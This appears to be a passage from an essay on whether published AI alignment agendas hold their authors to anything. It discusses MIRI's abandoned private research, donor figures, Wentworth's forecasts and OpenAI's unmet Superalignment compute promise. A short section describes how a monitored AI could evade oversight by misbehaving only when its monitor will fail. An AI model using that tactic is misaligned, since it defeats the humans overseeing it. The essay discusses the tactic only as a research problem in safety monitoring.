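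In December 2019, MIRI said its progress was steady but its concrete results were disappointing. A year later, MIRI (2020) published a statement from Soares that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was slow progress, since a solution would be useless if it came after the AI it was meant for. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to different experiments.

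Outsiders learned from this that two senior people had lost confidence, but not what those two had tried. Outsiders could not tell which of the three explanations was right, and another group could unknowingly repeat the whole attempt. Taylor's account of a much smaller failure was more useful to other researchers, because she linked to the work she now considered a dead end and explained what had been wrong with how she chose problems. Still, MIRI deserves credit for volunteering an admission that no outsider could have forced. It also held no fundraiser that winter, because it wanted firmer plans to show donors first.

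MIRI stayed with the private programme for more than three years, while Taylor stayed with the published AAMLS agenda for about one. This may only mean that the private work looked more promising to those doing it, but people can clearly get attached to a plan they have never published.

### What donors did after 2018

MIRI's first fundraiser after the new policy raised much less than the one before. *Fundraising success* (2018) reported $2,504,625 from 358 donors for the 2017 campaign, and *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) reported $951,817 from 348. The total fell by 62% but the number of donors fell by only 3%, so the average gift dropped from about $7,000 to about $2,700.

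If donors had left because they could no longer judge the research, the number of donors should have fallen too. MIRI pointed to cryptocurrency prices, which were much lower than a year earlier, and cryptocurrency holders supplied only about 6% of the 2018 total. MIRI had also asked for less because it had already raised about $4.3 million that year. The figures are consistent with wealthy supporters having less to give, but they would look much the same if a few large donors had doubts about secrecy.

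MIRI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, increased its support. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a grant of $2,652,500 over two years. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750, also over two years. With the rest of the 2019 grant, this came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of what MIRI (2020) expected to spend.

Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI was 15 times the size of its 2016 grant, although most of MIRI's research was now private. Open Philanthropy explained publicly that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and that a committee's combined judgments had set the amount. About eight months after MIRI announced the grant, its leaders dropped the private programme as their main focus.

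Secrecy does not seem to have cost MIRI much money, although Soares had expected it to. Members of the committee may have known more than the public. A funder can review confidential work, as Open Philanthropy had done with logical induction in 2016. Ordinary donors had no such access and had to rely on MIRI's reputation or the larger funder's judgment. The grant was for general support, so MIRI broke no promise to Open Philanthropy by changing direction.

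MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. In 2023 it shifted its strategy toward policy and communications, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. A donor would not have expected this shift from reading either of its published agendas. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and they had been surprised by how seriously the public and policymakers took warnings about extinction. At least one colleague disagreed and thought MIRI was still better suited to research.

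Donors still supported MIRI. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors in its first campaign since 2019. Another $1.6 million in matching funds brought the total to $3.4 million, short of the $6 million goal. More than half the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the money. In early 2026 MIRI received another $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. These donors knew that MIRI had changed course several times, so they were probably paying for its staff and its view of the danger rather than for delivery on a particular agenda.

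### Evidence from science funding

The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied whether scientists do better when they are free to change direction. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) compares two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people for several years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change their plans. The National Institutes of Health mostly funds defined projects, with shorter cycles and less forgiving renewals.

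Howard Hughes picks unusually promising scientists, so a simple comparison would overstate the benefits of its approach. The economists instead compared its investigators with winners of prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to those who most resembled the investigators. They measured how each group's output changed after the Howard Hughes appointments. By their estimate, an appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also failed more often. They were 35% more likely to publish papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' ages.

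These results support Taylor's worry about rigid plans, but they apply only partly to alignment. A Howard Hughes appointment brings money and prestige as well as freedom, and the study cannot fully separate their effects. It also measures success by citations, which are a better measure in biology, where other scientists can test a result, than in a field where experts disagree about what progress would look like. And a published agenda is much less binding than a project grant, since nobody stopped Taylor from working on something else.

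The study doesn't support secrecy either, because Howard Hughes investigators publish their results, and peers review their work before the institute renews their appointments. MIRI's funding after 2018 gave it similar freedom to change direction, but outsiders saw much less of its work.

### Revising a plan in public

A researcher can avoid some of these drawbacks by putting a date on a plan and revising it openly. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has done this since publishing *The Plan* (2021). He proposed to clear up basic confusions about what agents are and then build an AI that learns human values. Most of his own work has focused on abstraction, especially whether very different minds will settle on the same concepts.

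A box of gas shows why a person and an advanced AI might arrive at the same concepts. The molecules collide constantly, and each collision magnifies any uncertainty about their motion. Soon nearly all the detailed information is useless for prediction, but the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box still help. The person and the AI would both end up describing the gas in those terms. Wentworth hopes to find similar summaries for things like trees and people, so that researchers could locate human concepts inside an AI and point it at the right ones.

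His original post contained several forecasts that readers could check later.

| Forecast in 2021 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions, ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022 | Missed, as he acknowledged at the end of 2022 |
| Alignment research gains a shared set of questions and tools within about five years | He thought it was on course in 2022 and had largely given up hope by the end of 2024 |
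| A better than 50% chance that the plan works in time | "Definitely below 50%" in 2024, with no figure in 2025 |
| Human-level AI in 10 to 15 years, as a median | By 2024, either about ten years or two to three, depending on whether the new reasoning models could improve themselves |

He was candid about failures. In late 2022 he wrote that theory had gone faster than he expected and practice slower, which can be a sign that a theory has lost touch with reality. In the 2024 update to *The Plan* he reported that he and his colleague David Lorell had spent three or four months trying to build an image editor based on their theory. They hoped it would let people change natural features of a picture, such as the position of someone's head. It did not work very well and taught them little, and he called the project "a pretty major mistake". He also guessed that excitement about reasoning models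 was overblown, in which case a new slump in AI was likely within about a year. Nearly two years later, no such slump has happened.

The updates took him little effort, at roughly one post a year, and they let him change his mind without embarrassment. He stopped treating value learning as the only target and began to consider other targets for an AI, such as accepting correction. But he wrote in 2022 that this had not changed his daily work at all. His explanation is that he looks for obstacles that many different plans would run into. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he wrote that he was not really trying to make the plan happen, and argued that understanding abstraction was such an obstacle for interpreting AI systems, the theory of agents and even philosophy.

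This is a sensible way to choose problems when the future is uncertain, but it makes lock-in hard to detect. A researcher who has found an obstacle common to every plan will keep working on it as the plans change, and so will a researcher who is attached to a favorite subject. To tell them apart, readers need enough technical judgment to decide whether the obstacle is as general as the researcher believes. Dated forecasts help a little more, because if abstraction is the right problem, work on it should eventually produce usable tools, and Wentworth expected some in 2022.

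In the latest update to *The Plan*, from 2025, Wentworth described the pair's main mathematical idea as a major foothold and wrote that they were now looking for the next one, without knowing what it would look like. One commenter cited the 2024 post, in which Wentworth had estimated that the two of them needed to be three or four times as productive to be basically on track. The commenter thought their results did not justify believing they were that close, but admitted to not having followed the details since mid-2024. Outsiders could not have made that comparison for MIRI's private programme. However, Wentworth can still choose which estimates to update, and in 2025 he left out the odds of success.

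## Do the plans that AI companies and funders publish hold them to anything?

AI companies and large funders also publish documents about alignment research, and these organizations' choices affect far more work than MIRI's or Wentworth's. Some of the documents are plans, and others list open problems for other people to work on. An organization can be held to a document only if it has promised to do something in it.

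### The 2022 challenge

In 2022 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a short account of its plan to align advanced AI. It would train some AI systems with human feedback, some to help people judge AI systems' work, and some to do alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with this approach, which they saw as a version of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but they praised OpenAI for having a plan and publishing it. In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, their colleague Rob Bensinger asked Anthropic and DeepMind, two other leading AI companies, to do the same.

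They thought that even a plan they considered wrong was worth having, because writing it down forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place. Its staff can then notice contradictions and see what must change when new evidence arrives. Outsiders can debate the plan, and companies can compete to have the most sensible one. One crucial assumption in OpenAI's plan was that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. If that is false, people can't safely leave the research to machines and just check the results. One reader who took up the challenge found the plan surprisingly good, but wanted OpenAI to decide in advance where it would stop and what the danger signs would be.

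MIRI, which was keeping most of its own research private, accepted that companies might leave some details vague, such as insights that could help others build more powerful AI.

Yudkowsky's impression was that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had a plan. Soares guessed that individuals at each company had plans or parts of plans, but that neither company had agreed on one. MIRI had not checked with either company before publishing. A critic thought it should have, since an email would have taken little effort. He would have been very surprised if the companies had done hardly any strategic thinking, but less surprised if they had no agreed document. Bensinger replied that people should be able to criticize AI companies without clearing drafts with them first, and that readers should trust MIRI less if it turned out to be wrong. The critic was right that MIRI's evidence was thin, but the exchange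 also supports MIRI's request, because people who followed the field closely could not tell whether two of its most important companies had a plan.

Anthropic published a general statement of its position, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the following March. It said that its motto had been "show, don't tell", and that it was writing now because more people had become aware of AI progress, so it is hard to say whether MIRI's challenge had any influence. DeepMind's alignment team shared slides from a talk about the threats it was worried about, its high-level plan, and how its projects fitted in. It later changed the title because some readers had taken the slides for all the team had to say about an alignment plan, when it had only meant to offer "partial communication rather than no communication".

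### What OpenAI promised in 2023

OpenAI went further in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

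The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To train it, they would use AI systems to help people judge tasks that are hard to judge alone. They would check the result with automated searches for bad behavior and for problems inside the model. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods could detect them. Outsiders could follow this last test fairly easily, since a method that misses a model known to be misaligned has clearly failed.

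OpenAI also included a success criterion in a footnote, which said that solving the problem would include providing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. This left outsiders to judge much of OpenAI's success, which neither of MIRI's agendas had done. OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on the problem. Compute is computing power, which in practice means access to many specialized chips. None of the agendas from MIRI, CHAI or Kosoy combines a deadline, an overall success criterion and a promise of resources.

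### What the team received

The team never got close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to six people familiar with its work (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It had to rely on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between reassessments. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. In one experiment, it trained GPT-4 on answers from the much weaker GPT-2 to imitate people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. One source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

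In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them, less than 11 months into a planned four years. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research efforts.

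Sutskever had voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and lost his influence when Altman returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the compute problems got worse after that, while one said they had been there from the start. Several described Sutskever as the only person on the team with enough influence to win its share of compute. If so, the public promise had little force inside the company without a powerful executive to defend it.

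Tech Brew reports that a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share of compute at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Whether giving the team 2% of the July 2023 compute in its first year would have broken the promise depends on how the promised 20% was meant to be calculated. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate it, and gave three possible readings.

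| Reading of the promise | Due in the first year | Portion delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year for four years | 20% | One tenth |
| 5% a year for four years | 5% | Two fifths |
| 1% or 2% a year for three years, then the rest | 1% or 2% | All of it |

On the last reading, OpenAI would have been on schedule, and nobody could have shown that it had broken its promise until the four years were over. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company later had ten times as much, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total. But such growth can't explain the shortfall Kahn reported, because his sources compared the team's share with the July 2023 amount.

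### Did the promise give outsiders any hold?

In a letter that Senator Schatz's office (2024) published in July, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what the actual percentage was. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would continue to uphold the commitment, as NDTV (2024) reported. OpenAI added that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company, not just to one team. The reply did not include a figure for how much compute safety research had received so far.

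The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's interpretation. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said that many teams would contribute. However, OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and treated making current products like ChatGPT safer as separate work. Its reply to the senators was about AI safety in general, which could include both. The senators had made such a broad reply easier by asking about "research on AI safety". They had also left out that the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023. They might have learned more by quoting the original sentence and asking how much of that compute had gone to superintelligence alignment.

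Still, a vaguer plan would have given outsiders even less to work with. Kahn had a number to check with his sources, and the senators had a promise to ask about. But this scrutiny didn't get the researchers their chips. Unhappy donors could give MIRI less money, while the Superalignment team depended on executives who had other uses for the compute.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have measured the team's compute, so outsiders also needed insiders to talk. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their equity, or both. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticized it. Altman said that he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it. In its reply to the senators, the company promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against current and former employees, except where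 the agreement was mutual. That change may help outsiders check future promises more than clearer wording would.

### What the companies have published since

Anthropic's 2025 *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists open problems that members of its Alignment Science team considered important. Anthropic called it a "tasting menu" and said it was not a list of work the team was doing, coordinating or supporting. The company did research in some of these areas but lacked the capacity to invest in many of the others.

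The problems are specific enough to be useful to other researchers. One is how to use an AI to monitor another AI whose intentions are uncertain. Suppose the second AI misbehaves in 1% of its tasks, and the monitor misses 1% of misbehavior. If the two are independent, misbehavior goes unnoticed in one task in 10,000. But if the AI can tell when the monitor will fail, and misbehaves only then, misbehavior goes unnoticed in one task in 100. Anthropic calls this kind of overlap between misbehavior and monitor failure a core challenge and asks for ways to make monitoring more effective. A researcher could make real progress on this problem without learning anything about Anthropic's own plans, and a donor could not fault Anthropic if nobody worked on it.

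Google DeepMind described its approach to misuse and misalignment in a 2025 paper of more than 100 pages. The paper proposes two lines of defense against misalignment. Better training and oversight should help produce an aligned model, and monitoring and access controls should limit the damage if the model is misaligned anyway. The paper leaves goal drift and new risks from superintelligence for future work.

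Critics complained that this was not a plan for superintelligence. One of the paper's authors replied that he did not think it made sense to have the kind of plan they meant. In his experience, a roadmap suits a project of up to about ten person-years, but not a large and complicated one. His approach was to forecast capabilities and risks, work out how to address them, and repeat. He also rejected the common claim that every company simply plans to have AI do its alignment research. He compared using AI this way to hiring more staff, which nobody would call a safety plan.

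A critic offered ten-to-one odds that projects like Apollo and Manhattan had early roadmaps for their central problems, even if many details later changed. The author answered that, by this standard, the paper was a roadmap too, so they disagreed partly about what "plan" means. The author was right that fixing every step in advance would be a mistake, and Taylor's experience with AAMLS supports him. But it is nearly impossible for a company to break a plan to "forecast, respond, repeat". Outsiders would need to see some of the forecasts, with dates, to tell whether the company was following it.

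Companies also don't always provide the resources for what their safety teams propose. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on artificial general intelligence safety and alignment, told Wiblin in a December 2025 interview that he thought choosing the right safety work was less of a challenge than implementing it within the competing constraints of a leading AI company. The Superalignment team's experience fits this view, since the team had a detailed approach but could not get the compute to carry it out. An agenda signed only by researchers would not have bound the executives who controlled the compute.

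### What funders' agendas commit them to

The funder Schmidt Sciences published *The Science of Trustworthy AI* as an agenda for 2026. Its questions cover how to predict and measure misalignment, how to prevent it in ways that hold up in new situations, and how to oversee systems that are better than people at a task. The questions are meant to guide applicants, who do the research if they win a grant. Applicants can also propose work outside the list if it clearly serves the same scientific aim.

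This makes the agenda hard for Schmidt Sciences to break, but outsiders can still compare it with the grants the funder makes. If most of the money went to projects unrelated to the published questions, applicants could reasonably complain. Schmidt Sciences also asks for success criteria, which many alignment researchers leave out of their own agendas. For example, when a test seems to detect deception, the funder wants to know what evidence would justify relying on the test and what would prove it unreliable. An applicant can supply a success criterion by answering that question in advance.

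In its agenda for learning theory, UK AISI separates established problems from questions on which it knows of no earlier work, which helps outsiders judge whether a result is new. One of the questions it considers new, which draws on Kosoy's agenda, is how to describe hypotheses so that an agent can both plan well and learn in a reasonable amount of time. An answer could allow safety proofs to apply to real systems. The question's inclusion is modest evidence that Kosoy's work is relevant to alignment, because it comes from a funder rather than from Kosoy's own agenda. But the institute lists many questions, and adding one takes little effort, so a large grant for work on it would be stronger evidence.

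### How outsiders keep track

Few donors have time to read all of this. The consultancy Arb Research produces an annual *Shallow review of technical AI safety*, funded by Coefficient Giving. The 2025 edition covers the year to the end of November and has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The number rose both because the field grew and because the reviewers searched more thoroughly.

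The reviewers gathered more than 3,000 candidate links from papers, forums, blogs and conferences. Language models helped filter and sort the links, and the reviewers then went through the results by hand. They divided about 70 research agendas among themselves and spent around two hours on each entry. Entries typically explain how the work is supposed to help and name some of the people involved, and many include criticisms or funders. The reviewers asked 10 friends in AI safety to read the draft, then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

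Arb Research counts any group of papers with similar methods, aims or leaders as an agenda, so some of the agendas in its review have no author who ever promised anything. The reviewers call the largest, which covers the routine adjustments companies make to improve their models' behavior, "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". But the review is useful for spotting work that has stopped. The reviewers moved agendas without public results that year to the bottom of the list, and put inactive ones in a section called the Graveyard. For most of these, they first asked the people involved whether they had missed anything. A donor can compare one year's edition with the next and ask what happened to an agenda that has disappeared.

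The method works badly for private research. The reviewers used only public information, and they acknowledge that their review mostly covers work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. A review like this would have shown little of what MIRI was doing between 2018 and 2020.

In the 2025 edition of Arb Research's review, the entry for OpenAI's public alignment agenda is "None". Arb Research notes that one OpenAI researcher, Boaz Barak, offers personal views, and that OpenAI had not named a team to succeed Superalignment. OpenAI was still doing safety research. The review lists several safety teams at the company and 13 examples of their work, compared with 14 for Google DeepMind and 21 for Anthropic. These are selected examples, so the counts don't show which company did the most.

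The entry also quotes Altman saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". That might explain why OpenAI had no common agenda, but it fits poorly with what happened to Superalignment, whose researchers knew what they wanted to work on and could not get the chips for it. OpenAI may have had a detailed internal plan in 2025, as Anthropic and DeepMind may have had in 2022. Without a published plan, outsiders who counted OpenAI's papers still could not tell which of its intended projects it had dropped.
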